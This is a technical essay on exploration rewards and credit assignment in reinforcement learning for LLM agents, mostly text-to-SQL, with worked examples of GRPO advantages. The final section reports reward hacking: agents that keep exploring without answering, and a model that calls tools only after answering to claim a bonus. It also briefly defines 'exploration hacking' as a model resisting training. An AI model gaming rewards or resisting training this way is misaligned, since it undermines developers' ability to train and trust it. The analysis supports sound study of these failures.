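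Pretrained language models start from a better position than the robot cook. Before any exploration training, even Jian and colleagues' small model could answer nearly half of BIRD's development questions when given the schema. The second premise is therefore most plausible for small models, hard questions and long tasks, and it would be misleading to state it as a general truth about text-to-SQL.

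Liu and colleagues break the circle with a method called DREAM, which trains the two policies on separate objectives. Each training problem has an identifying number. An encoder turns that number into a code z, and the task policy trains with z in place of any exploration results:

maximise E[V_task(z; μ)] − λ · I(z; μ)

I(z; μ) is the mutual information between the code and the problem, meaning how much the code reveals about it. The penalty removes from z whatever the task policy doesn't need. The exploration policy then earns a reward for actions that make z easier to guess:

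rₜ = log q(z | τ₀…τₜ₊₁) − log q(z | τ₀…τₜ) − c

Here q is a decoder that predicts z from the exploration so far, and c is a small penalty per step. This is an information-gain reward in which z replaces the correct answer. A rough equivalent for SQL would let the model practise writing queries with the needed tables already in its prompt and separately reward it for finding those tables.

Liu and colleagues prove that rewarding exploration separately greatly reduces the training needed on a small artificial task. One exploration action reveals which problem the agent faces, and each problem has one action that earns a reward. An end-to-end learner has to take both actions together before it can learn the value of the first, whereas DREAM's decoder learns from the revealing action alone. With eight actions, eight problems and a single step, the end-to-end learner needs about 64 times as many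 samples, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that both learners act at random and store their estimates in a table, so it is little help in estimating how much training a pretrained model would save.

Liu and colleagues tested agents on a grid where coloured buses led to unknown destinations. DREAM learned to ride the useful buses or read a map first, while two end-to-end methods did no better than an agent that never explored. The researchers designed these tasks so that exploring would require different behaviour from reaching the goal, which favours a method that separates the two.

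### What the proof assumes

Separate objectives are safe only if J reaches its maximum when both are optimised. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for DREAM. In their proof, the task policy earns the maximum reward when it receives z from the encoder. Sufficiently long exploration lets the decoder recover the same distribution over z, so the task policy can use the decoder's z instead and earn just as much.

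The proof needs an identifier for every training problem, which is easy to supply for a database. It also assumes that the problems are ergodic, which here ensures that the agent can reach every part of a problem and gather all the relevant information in one exploration. Databases fit this assumption well because reading one table doesn't prevent the model from reading another, and a model with read-only access can't make irreversible mistakes as a robot can.

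The required length of exploration is harder to provide. For instance, ReEx-SQL's interaction limits may be too tight for searching a very large database. The proof also assumes that both policies reach their optimum and that the networks can represent it. A real training run stops well before the optimum and covers few databases, so a model may do well on those and still search poorly on a new one.

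In practice, two further differences matter more than the formal conditions. First, a database agent usually explores and answers with the same weights, so training one skill can damage the other. When Wang and colleagues trained their agent only on whether its search results contained the answer, exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then collapsed, although the search score kept rising. Second, DREAM learns which information is relevant from the task reward. Text-to-SQL designers usually decide this from a gold query, which can be wrong, and the proof does not cover this substitute.

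Even where the second premise holds, the conclusion needs more support. Exploration may need help, but a separate reward is only one way to provide it. Defenders of outcome-only training prefer other ways, and a badly chosen reward can make the final result worse.

### How a bonus changes the best policy

Suppose that a designer adds 0.05 to the outcome reward for every lookup, and that the model can follow one of two policies on the sales database. It can list the tables and open the two it needs, or it can open all five and sometimes confuse their columns:

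| Policy | Lookups | Correct queries | Outcome reward | With 0.05 per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open two tables | 3 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Open all five | 6 | 70% | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first policy scores higher on the outcome reward alone, but the bonus puts the second ahead. A perfect training algorithm would then find the second policy, which is ten points less accurate. The ranking changes when the bonus for the three extra lookups exceeds 0.10, or about 0.033 per lookup.

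A reward for relevant findings can have the same effect. If the model finds on average 85% of the needed items when it opens two tables and all of them when it opens five, adding recall with a weight of 1 gives totals of 1.65 and 1.70. Opening five tables again scores higher, even though the added reward counts only items the question needed.

The problem is much older than language models. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. When they added a reward for progress, the program rode in circles and collected the reward repeatedly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, warn that each added reward of this kind gives a model something new to exploit.

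Earlier researchers also tried to avoid the conflict by training two policies. It is common to add a novelty bonus to the task reward, such as one that shrinks each time the agent revisits a state. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) shows that the results depend heavily on the size of the bonus and how fast it fades. Its method, DeRL, trains an exploration policy on the task reward plus the bonus, and a second policy on the task reward alone, using the data the first one collected. The bonus then can't alter the second policy's goal.

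Several versions of DeRL needed up to about 40% fewer interactions than comparable methods. Training sometimes became unstable when the exploration and exploitation policies diverged, because the exploitation policy had to learn from actions it would rarely take itself. Schäfer and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising the difference between the two policies.

This solution does not carry over directly to a database agent. DeRL explores in the older sense of trying varied behaviour during training, so it can discard the exploration policy afterwards. A database agent must look things up every time it answers a question, so the policy shaped by the bonus remains in use.

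### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A move to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and a move back costs one. The bicycle could no longer profit from riding in circles, because each loop would return it to the same potential.

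To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over a whole rollout that starts in s₀ and ends after T steps. With discounting, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term does not depend on the model's actions, so it shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same amount.

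In the sales example, Φ could be the share of the seven needed tables and columns that the model has seen so far, with a value of zero once it submits an answer. Listing the tables reveals two of the seven items, opening `orders` reveals three more, and opening `customers` reveals the last two. With γ = 1, the extra rewards are:

| Rollout | List tables | Open `orders` | Open `customers` | Open other tables | Submit | Total |
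|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2/7 | +3/7 | +2/7 | – | −1 | 0 |
| C | +2/7 | +3/7 | – | – | −5/7 | 0 |
| D | +2/7 | +3/7 | +2/7 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

At the end, the reward the model received for exploring is subtracted. If Φ kept its value at the end instead, A and D would each gain 1 and C would gain 5/7. That would be an ordinary recall bonus, which can change the best policy. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* also rewards the difference between successive scores, but it omits this final subtraction, so using a difference does not by itself guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

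Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other choices can be safe in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies. In the two-policy example, a bonus of 0.02 per lookup would have been harmless, but the designer would have needed the success rates in advance to know that.

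### Why the shaping cancels in GRPO

Potential-based shaping seems to be just what the argument for a separate reward requires, since it pays for exploration without changing the goal. In standard GRPO, however, it does nothing. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. All rollouts in a group start from the same question and so from the same state s₀. If rollout i has outcome reward rᵢ, its total with shaping is

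```
rᵢ′ = rᵢ + Σₜ [Φ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ,ₜ)]
    = rᵢ + 0 − Φ(s₀)
```

Every reward in the group changes by the same constant. The group's mean changes by that constant too, and its standard deviation stays as it was:

```
Aᵢ′ = ((rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − (mean − Φ(s₀))) / std
    = (rᵢ − mean) / std
    = Aᵢ
```

The advantages and updates are identical. This holds for any potential, however accurate, and for rollouts of different lengths. So B and C still have the same advantage, although B's search was much better, and the model still learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong.

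The cancellation is a stronger result than the theorem in one respect, because it leaves each individual update exactly as it was, whether or not the theorem applies. The theorem is about the best policy for the original objective, so it may be of little use for predicting what GRPO will learn. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO does not in general follow the gradient of that objective, because dividing by the standard deviation gives different questions different weights.

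The derivation assumes zero potential at the end and consistent discounting. If a designer computed F with γ below 1 but added up the rewards without discounting, the sum would include a leftover penalty for every step a rollout spends in a state with high potential. In the sales example, this would discourage the model from checking anything further once it had found the right tables.

### Credit for single steps

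Shaping can affect training only if the algorithm gives different steps of a rollout different credit. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers algorithms that estimate the value of each action. It shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates already include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an early guess at which states are promising. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it can't be initialized with that guess.

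One way to give steps separate credit is to add up the rewards from each step to the end of the rollout. With shaping, the step taken in state sₜ then gets rᵢ − Φ(sₜ). When B and C submit their queries, those steps get 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and 0.2 − 5/7 ≈ −0.51. B's final step is penalised more, which is right, because the model already had everything it needed. But Φ is zero at the first lookup, so that step gets 0.2 in both rollouts. Before any normalisation, subtracting Φ(sₜ) acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise in the updates but does not change their average direction.

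Crediting each step only with its own immediate reward has a larger effect. Opening `customers` in B would then earn 2/7 even though the final query was wrong. But the deduction at the end would no longer count against the lookups, so the best policy would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026, preprint) shows how badly step-level rewards can go wrong. Language models act in text-based environments such as ALFWorld, a simulated household, and earn a small reward when their predictions of the next observation improve. The reward is the difference between successive scores, so its total over a rollout never exceeds 0.1, compared with 10 for completing an ALFWorld task. Even so, all eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but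 completing almost no tasks.

The 1999 theorem did not apply to these runs, because the potential depended on the model's own predictions and so changed with the policy. The cancellation did not apply either, because the training code normalised the rewards of individual steps, in groups of up to 200, and never used the total in which the differences cancel.

Keeping the reward small did not limit its effect, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that four rollouts all fail and earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Bonuses a tenth as large would give the same advantages. An exploration reward therefore has its full effect in the groups where the outcome reward has none. Its advocates want this, but it also means that the outcome reward cannot counteract a flawed exploration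 reward in those groups. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success ended at 1% or less with each.

These results trace the collapse to the normalisation, because when Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the models did about as well as they had without the added reward, though no better. The results do not show that a reward for finding the right tables would collapse in the same way, since the reward tested was for predictions.

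## Giving exploration steps their own share of the credit

A training program can give exploration its own credit without scoring every step by splitting each rollout where the search ends and the query begins, then computing a second advantage that applies only to the search. Jian and colleagues train their database agent, TRUST-SQL, this way. They called the method Dual-Track GRPO in the first version of their paper, in March 2026, and now call it Phase-Aware GRPO. They also tried single-score mixing, which adds the exploration reward to the outcome reward and gives every token the same advantage, so the two methods can be compared directly.

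### Where the search ends

The boundary is the model's last proposal, the step at which it commits to a list of tables and columns. If aₜ is the action at step t, then

t_propose = max {t : aₜ is a proposal}

Everything the model writes up to and including that step counts as exploration, and everything after it counts as writing the query. The model may propose several lists in one rollout, but the exploration reward depends only on the last one.

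Requiring a proposal helps even when no reward depends on it. In a pilot study, Jian and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before any training of their own. The model had invented a table or column in 26.4% of its failures when it could explore and then answer directly, 14.2% when it also had to run a candidate query, and 2.8% when it had to make a proposal as well. Errors in the logic of the query rose from 268 to 330, which offset some of the benefit. They also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B on example rollouts, without reinforcement learning. It scored 46.2% on BIRD's development set with the proposal step and 45.1% without it, so the step alone seems to add about one percentage point.

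A candidate query counts as exploration if it comes before the last proposal. Suppose the model proposes `orders`, runs a candidate query, finds that it can't select a region, opens `customers` and proposes again. The tokens of that first query then count as exploration. This is probably not rare, because late in training the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 1.38 proposals per rollout, with the first at about step 2.2 and the last at about step 3.1.

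### Two advantages and one loss

Each rollout earns three rewards:

- **Execution:** the outcome reward of 1, 0.2 or 0 from the earlier example.
- **Format:** 0.1 if the model uses all four kinds of action in the required format and none of its calls to the database returns an error. A single failed lookup forfeits it.
- **Schema:** 1 if the last proposal exactly matches the tables and columns of the gold query, and 0 otherwise (by default, TRUST-SQL pays it only when the final query is also correct).

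The training program adds the execution and format rewards together and keeps the schema reward separate. It then applies the usual GRPO normalisation to each on its own, so every rollout has two advantages, A_full from the summed rewards and A_schema from the schema reward.

A mask restricts A_schema to the exploration tokens, and the loss combines the two parts:

L = L_full + λ · L_schema

L_full is the ordinary GRPO loss over all the tokens the model wrote, computed with A_full. L_schema is the same loss over the exploration tokens only, computed with A_schema. The weight λ determines how much the schema reward matters, and Jian and colleagues set it to 0.25 for all three model sizes. This weight has to multiply the loss because multiplying the schema reward by 0.25 would shrink its standard deviation by the same factor, and the normalisation would cancel the change.

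If we ignore clipping and length normalisation, the total push on each token is simple:

```
exploration token:   A_full + λ · A_schema
query token:         A_full
```

The exploration reward applies only to exploration tokens, while the reward for the final result applies in full to both exploration and query tokens.

Dave and colleagues, who use the method's earlier name, write that the two tracks do not overlap and that each token learns only from the reward for its own phase. This does not match the formulas, in which L_full covers the entire rollout. The mistake is easy to make because Jian and colleagues themselves write that the mask keeps exploration rewards from crediting the query "and vice versa". Their appendix is clearer and states that the full-track advantage applies to the complete rollout.

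### The five rollouts under mixing and separation

The question about the North region shows what the extra advantage does. The table uses the ungated schema reward, which the agent receives for an exact match even if its query is wrong, and again leaves out the format bonus. Mixing adds 0.25 times the schema reward to the outcome reward, and separation uses λ = 0.25.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Schema reward | Outcome only, all tokens | Mixing, all tokens | Separation, exploration tokens | Separation, query tokens |
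|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good search, correct query | 1 | 1 | +1.21 | +1.41 | +1.51 | +1.21 |
| B: good search, wrong query | 0.2 | 1 | −0.65 | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.65 |
| C: incomplete search, wrong query | 0.2 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.80 | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| D: whole schema, correct query | 1 | 0 | +1.21 | +0.89 | +1.00 | +1.21 |
| E: incomplete search, query fails | 0 | 0 | −1.11 | −1.22 | −1.32 | −1.11 |

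With mixing, the totals are 1.25, 0.45, 0.2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.474. With separation, the schema rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.490, so A_schema is +1.22 for A and B and −0.82 for the rest. The exploration tokens get a quarter of that, +0.31 or −0.20.

B's exploration now scores −0.34, which is better than C's −0.85 but still negative, so the update makes B's flawless search less likely, though by less than before. B's score would be positive in this group only if λ were above 0.53. The good search is still reinforced overall because A made the same lookups and got a large positive score. Their two scores average +0.58, compared with +0.28 under the outcome reward alone.

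Rollouts like B are common. Jian and colleagues classified 144 wrong answers from their finished eight-billion-parameter model and found that 96 had the right tables and columns but faulty logic, while 44 had the wrong tables or columns.

Mixing treats the exploration tokens almost as well as separation does. The gap between B and C is 0.53 under mixing and 0.51 under separation. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the query tokens. Under mixing, the query in B that forgot the date gets −0.27 instead of −0.65, because the good search before it reduces the penalty. The query in A also gets much more credit than the query in D, although both are correct. So in this example, separation mainly improves the training of the query, and the search benefits from either method.

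Mixing the rewards does more damage when the outcome rewards are equal. Suppose all five rollouts return the correct result, but only two propose exactly the needed columns. The totals are 1.25 for those two and 1 for the other three. Normalisation magnifies this small difference, so every token in the first two gets +1.22 and every token in the other three gets −0.82. Three correct queries become less likely because of a few unnecessary columns. With separate rewards, the query tokens in all five rollouts get zero and the exploration tokens get +0.31 or −0.20. The weight λ therefore limits the influence of the exploration reward even when the outcome rewards are equal, whereas a small weight inside a mixed reward does not.

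Letting the outcome advantage reach the exploration tokens also has a benefit. If the tracks did not overlap, D's search would get only A_schema, −0.82 before weighting, even though it led to a correct answer. The same would happen to a careful search that found the alternative route through `order_lines`. With the overlap, such a search still gets the outcome advantage of +1.00. The drawback is that the search in B, which fully separate tracks would reward, is partly penalized for a later mistake.

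The numbers for the exploration tokens assume no length normalisation. GRPO usually averages the loss over the tokens it covers. If L_schema is averaged over the exploration tokens alone, the average is over fewer tokens, so each one gets more weight than λ alone would give it. With λ at 0.25, the number for B's exploration tokens would turn positive if exploration made up less than about 47% of the tokens the model wrote. The order of B and C would stay the same.

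### What the ablation found

Jian and colleagues compared five versions of the training on BIRD's development set:

| Training | λ | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | – | 60.9 |
| Single-score mixing, schema reward weighted 0.25 | – | 58.7 |
| Credit separation | 0.125 | 64.0 |
| Credit separation | 0.25 | 64.5 |
| Credit separation | 0.375 | 54.2 |

Mixing the schema reward into the outcome reward was worse than using the outcome reward alone. Separating the credit was 3.6 points better than that baseline at the best weight (λ = 0.25), but 6.7 points worse at the highest (λ = 0.375). At the highest weight the number of turns rose sharply, and Jian and colleagues conclude that the agent kept exploring at the expense of writing queries. In the five-rollout example, the same increase in λ would change B's exploration advantage only from −0.34 to −0.19, so the collapse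 must come from small effects that add up over many updates. Anyone using the method would have to tune λ carefully, since a 50% increase turned the best result into the worst.

The headline claim is a 9.9% relative improvement over standard GRPO. That figure matches the comparison with mixing (64.5 / 58.7 ≈ 1.099), but the appendix defines standard GRPO as training without any schema reward, which scored 60.9%. The relative improvement over that baseline is about 5.9%. Dave and colleagues repeat the 9.9% figure as a gain over standard GRPO. The 5.9% figure is the better guide for deciding whether to add an exploration reward at all, because the alternative is usually to leave it out.

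It is hard to say how reliable even the smaller gain is. The development set has roughly 1,500 questions, so 3.6 points is about 55 questions. If the two models had answered different random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points. They answered the same questions, which probably makes this error smaller. However, it leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning, and Jian and colleagues report no repeated training with different seeds. Their four seeds change only how a finished model samples answers for majority voting. The resulting standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5 points show that the voting is stable but do not show whether a second training run would reach 64.5%, or whether a second run with λ at 0.375 would collapse. (A single run of reinforcement learning on the four-billion-parameter model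 took 60 hours on eight GPUs, so repeating all five versions would have been expensive.)

Jian and colleagues also don't report the model's size in the ablation. The finished four- and eight-billion-parameter models scored 64.9% and 65.8%, and a late checkpoint of the larger one scored 64.5%, so the ablation's scores are consistent with either size. Because they compared values of λ on the same questions as in their main results, the chosen value may look slightly better than it would on new questions. The half-point difference between 0.125 and 0.25 is only seven or eight questions, too few to favor either value.

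Jian and colleagues argue that mixing did worse than the outcome reward alone because combining exploration and query writing obscures the signal, which is plausible but not very specific. If the runs used the default schema reward, which requires a correct query, then B would have received no reward for its search, and a softer penalty for wrong queries can't be the explanation. A better explanation involves groups with only correct answers, which become more common as the model improves. In those groups, mixing makes correct queries less likely if their proposals contained extra columns. No experiment has tested this explanation.

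### Separate normalisation without a mask

Credit separation changes two things at once. It normalises the rewards separately, and it restricts one of the resulting advantages to certain tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, make only the first change. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes a separate advantage for each reward, adds the advantages together with whatever weights the designer chooses, and gives the sum to every token:

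A_sum = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A last step normalises A_sum over the whole training batch, so its size does not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

Two rollouts are enough to show what is lost when a program adds the rewards first. In this example, a correct search and a correct query each earn 1, the rewards have equal weights, and the last step is omitted.

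| First rollout | Second rollout | Totals | Advantages, rewards added first | Advantages, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | Search correct, query wrong | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Both wrong | Both correct | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| Search correct, query wrong | Search wrong, query correct | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When the program adds the rewards first, a rollout that got everything right has the same advantage as one that got only the search right, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. GDPO doubles the advantage when the second rollout is better in both respects. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes the values 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.)

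Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove a more general version for groups of three or more rollouts and rewards that can take any value. They train models to caption images, but the same argument applies to SQL. If the program adds the rewards together and the other rollouts are held fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total reward, so any two combinations of search and query scores with the same total get the same advantage.

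The last row of the table shows a limit of GDPO. One rollout searched well and the other wrote the correct query, but GDPO gives both zero because each rollout's two advantages cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO can recover a signal from such ties, and their example is a group of three rollouts in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). But by their own formula the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel there too. A token mask does help with the two rollouts in the table. With λ at 0.25, credit separation gives the wrong query −1 and the correct query +1, while the exploration tokens before them get −0.75 and +0.75.

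In the five-rollout example, GDPO with a weight of 0.25 on the schema advantage gives every token the values in the column for exploration tokens. The wrong query in B gets −0.34, which is closer to mixing (−0.27) than to separation (−0.65). GDPO preserves more of the difference between rollouts than mixing does, but a good search still reduces the penalty for a bad query.

Separate normalisation also changes the goal by favouring rarer successes. If one rollout in eight has the right schema, its schema advantage is +2.65, while a correct query that half the group achieved has an advantage of +1. Even with equal weights, the schema success counts more than twice as much. This may help when good searches are rare, but a designer who believed the two rewards were equally important would not have chosen it. In that case, rollouts with equal totals are equally good, and adding the rewards before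 normalising loses less than the examples suggest.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must choose the right function and fill in its parameters. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 4,000 examples with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, are averages over five training runs:

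| Model | Training | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5B | GRPO on the summed rewards | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B | The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B | GRPO on the summed rewards | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO is better in every column, and the five runs make this more convincing than a single comparison. But the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so normalising them separately also gives format much more weight. Multiplying the format reward by a larger number might have produced some of the same gain, and this experiment did not include such a run. Removing the division by the standard deviation left the model unable to learn the format at all. This matters for exploration rewards too, because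 removing that division stopped the collapse in Wang's experiments on predicting observations.

Results on programming problems are weaker. GDPO raised the pass rate of a seven-billion-parameter model by 1.1 to 3.3 points on all four benchmarks when it used two rewards, one for passing tests and one for keeping correct answers short. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but it produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

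None of these rewards is given for exploration, so GDPO's results provide little direct evidence about lookups. They matter here mainly because they suggest a comparison missing from the TRUST-SQL ablation. Jian and colleagues report a 5.8-point difference between mixing and a method with both separate normalisation and a mask, but no run with separate normalisation alone. Some of the gain they attribute to assigning credit to the right tokens could therefore come from the normalisation. Running GDPO on the same two rewards would show how much.

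### Comparing single actions

Credit separation assigns a single advantage to the whole search, so if the model opens four tables and only the third is useful, all four lookups get the same advantage. *A2Agent* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit further. It trains agents for code localisation, which means finding the files, classes and functions that a programmer would have to change to fix a reported problem. The gold locations are those that the actual fix changed.

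Every turn of a rollout earns a reward equal to the share of gold locations that it newly reveals, added up over the three levels. The last turn earns F1 scores for the final answer and a discovery-commit reward, which is the share of the gold locations seen during the search that the agent then includes in its answer. The return from turn t is the discounted sum of everything from that turn on:

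Gₜ = Σₖ₌ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ, with γ = 0.9

To judge an action fairly, the training program should compare it with other actions in the same situation. Exact matches are rare, because each rollout accumulates its own history. Kim and colleagues therefore group the turns, across eight rollouts for the same problem, that follow the same last K actions. Within each group they subtract the mean return and divide by the standard deviation. They do this for K = 1 and K = 2 and combine the results with the ordinary advantage A for the whole rollout:

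Aₜ = (1/6) · A + (1/3) · Aₜ⁽¹⁾ + (1/2) · Aₜ⁽²⁾

A turn with no match at some value of K gets zero for that term, but the first term still provides a learning signal for that turn.

The idea also works for databases, where the same lookup on unchanged data returns the same result. In the sales example, rollouts A, B, C and D all list the tables and then open `orders`. Suppose that each turn earns the share of the seven needed tables and columns that it newly reveals, that the final query earns the outcome reward, and that there are no proposals. For K = 2, the third turn then looks like this:

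| Rollout | Third action | Return from the third turn | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens `customers` | 2/7 + 0.9 · 1 ≈ 1.19 | +1.26 |
| B | Opens `customers` | 2/7 + 0.9 · 0.2 ≈ 0.47 | −0.60 |
| C | Submits its query | 0.2 | −1.29 |
| D | Opens `customers`, then three more tables | 2/7 + 0.9⁴ · 1 ≈ 0.94 | +0.63 |

Opening `customers` averages +0.43, while submitting the query too early gets −1.29, which shows that C's mistake was to stop searching after `orders`. A also scores higher than D, but only because the discount reduces the reward for a correct answer after three unnecessary lookups. B's good decision still gets a negative score because its return includes the failed query.

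Matching only the last two actions can be misleading, because two agents may have made the same last two searches even though one had found the right file much earlier. That agent has fewer new locations left to discover, so its return will tend to be lower whatever it does next. Matching longer histories would fix this but leave most turns without a match, and Kim and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at two actions.

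They also replace the GRPO loss with one that trains the model to imitate its own rollouts. Each action's tokens get a positive weight of exp(1.5 · Aₜ), limited to between 0.1 and 3. Poor actions therefore have little influence on training, but unlike GRPO, this loss never directly lowers their probability.

The ablation used Qwen3-8B and the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The scores are F1 for each level:

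| Training | Files | Classes and modules | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.5 | 42.3 | 34.3 |
| Per-turn rewards only | 71.0 | 45.6 | 38.7 |
| With history grouping | 71.7 | 46.4 | 39.6 |
| With discovery-commit reward | 72.2 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
| With both | 73.3 | 48.0 | 41.0 |

Grouping turns by their history adds 0.7 to 1.1 points, in a single evaluation run. The discovery-commit reward adds somewhat more. It targets failures like rollout B, in which the agent finds the right place and then fails to use it. These made up over 40% of failures in every baseline that Kim and colleagues examined. The largest gain, 3.3 to 4.4 points, comes from replacing GRPO with the version that has neither addition. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to the per-turn rewards, but if the GRPO baseline kept its usual loss, the change of loss could explain part of it.

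## How agents exploit exploration rewards

Credit separation controls which tokens an exploration reward affects, but it can't fix a reward that pays for the wrong behaviour. An agent hacks an exploration reward when training changes its lookups in a way that earns more without helping it answer. Agents have done this by making more lookups than they need, by making lookups only so that the program will count them, and by reading everything at once. They can also gather information and then ignore it, which happens even when no reward is meant for exploration. ("Exploration hacking" usually means something else, namely a model that avoids exploring during training in order to resist being changed.)

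### Looking things up instead of answering

*SQLEnv* is a small text-to-SQL project that trains a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model starts with only the table names and has 15 steps to describe tables, sample rows, run queries and submit an answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. Lookups earn much less, about 0.015 for describing a new table and up to 0.15 for a query whose result comes closer to the correct one.

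In one version, the program added up the rewards for progress until they reached a cap, and the agent kept exploring and never answered. The developers point out that exploration can earn only about 0.3 in 15 steps, so an agent that never answers always scores below one that answers correctly. But early in training, the model gets almost every question wrong. Suppose it has collected 0.05 after four steps and could collect another 0.20 by continuing to the limit. Because answering ends the rollout, doing so at that point raises the expected reward only if the answer has more than a 20% chance of being correct. The model would do best to explore until the last step and then answer, but it has little opportunity to learn this when its answers have hardly ever earned anything.

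The developers solved the problem by rewarding the change from one query result to the next, so that a worse result costs the agent something. They give no measurements for the version that failed. They do compare the final reward across three policies:

| Policy | Correct answers | Average reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% | 0.247 | 15.0 |
| Trained model | About 30% | About 0.35 | 3.5 |
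| Always correct | 100% | 1.168 | 3.5 |

Correct answers account for about 0.30 of the trained model's reward, which leaves roughly 0.05 for exploration. Random actions earn about five times as much from exploration without answering any questions. The two policies' average rewards differ by only 0.10, so a developer who watched only the average could easily miss the difference between a useful agent and a useless one. Running a random policy through the reward program before training is an easy way to detect this problem.

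Agents can make too many lookups without exploiting a reward. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the model to imitate single steps, half of which described a table. It learned to keep describing tables indefinitely, although no reward had encouraged this. To show that a reward causes the behaviour, one would have to show that the behaviour grows when the reward is present but not when it is absent. TRUST-SQL comes closer to showing this, because its rollouts grew longer when Jian and colleagues gave the schema reward too much weight or gave it for wrong answers.

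Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early case of the same problem. Their simulated bicycle agent was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Penalizing lost progress, as *SQLEnv* does, would have helped there too.

An agent can also exploit a reward for novelty by repeating an action whose result is always new. Burda and colleagues (2018) studied agents that earned a reward for seeing things they could not predict. They put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. Because the next picture was always unpredictable, the agent could keep earning the reward without going anywhere, and it took much longer to learn to reach the goal. A similar problem can occur with a database. If a program rewards every result that the agent has not seen before, the agent can repeatedly request five random rows from `orders`.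 The rows will nearly always be new, but they will soon stop helping the agent answer the question.

### Answering first and calling tools afterwards

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images with tools that zoom in, rotate or draw on the picture. In one comparison they added a bonus from an earlier system, DeepEyes:

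bonus = 1[the answer is correct] · 1[the model called at least one tool]

The bonus made the model call tools somewhat more often, but many of the calls were redundant. In example rollouts, the model often gave its answer before using the tools. Dong and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking.

The model gets the bonus only if its answer is correct. This did not prevent the hack, because the formula requires a correct answer and a call, but not that the call contributed to the answer. A model that can already answer a question unaided can get the whole bonus by making one pointless call. A database agent could do the same by writing its final query in its reasoning, opening `staff`, and then submitting the query unchanged.

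A designer could count only the calls that come before the answer, but the model might then delay writing an answer it had already reached. Changing the result of a call and checking whether the answer changes too would be more reliable.

The evidence for this hack comes from reading rollouts, and Dong and colleagues do not report how often it occurred. Compared with training on answers alone, the bonus raised the score on rotated and flipped documents from 62.6 to 71.1 but lowered accuracy on one test with high-resolution images from 92.2% to 84.3%. Tools are useful for reading an upside-down document, so some of the extra calls there were probably genuine.

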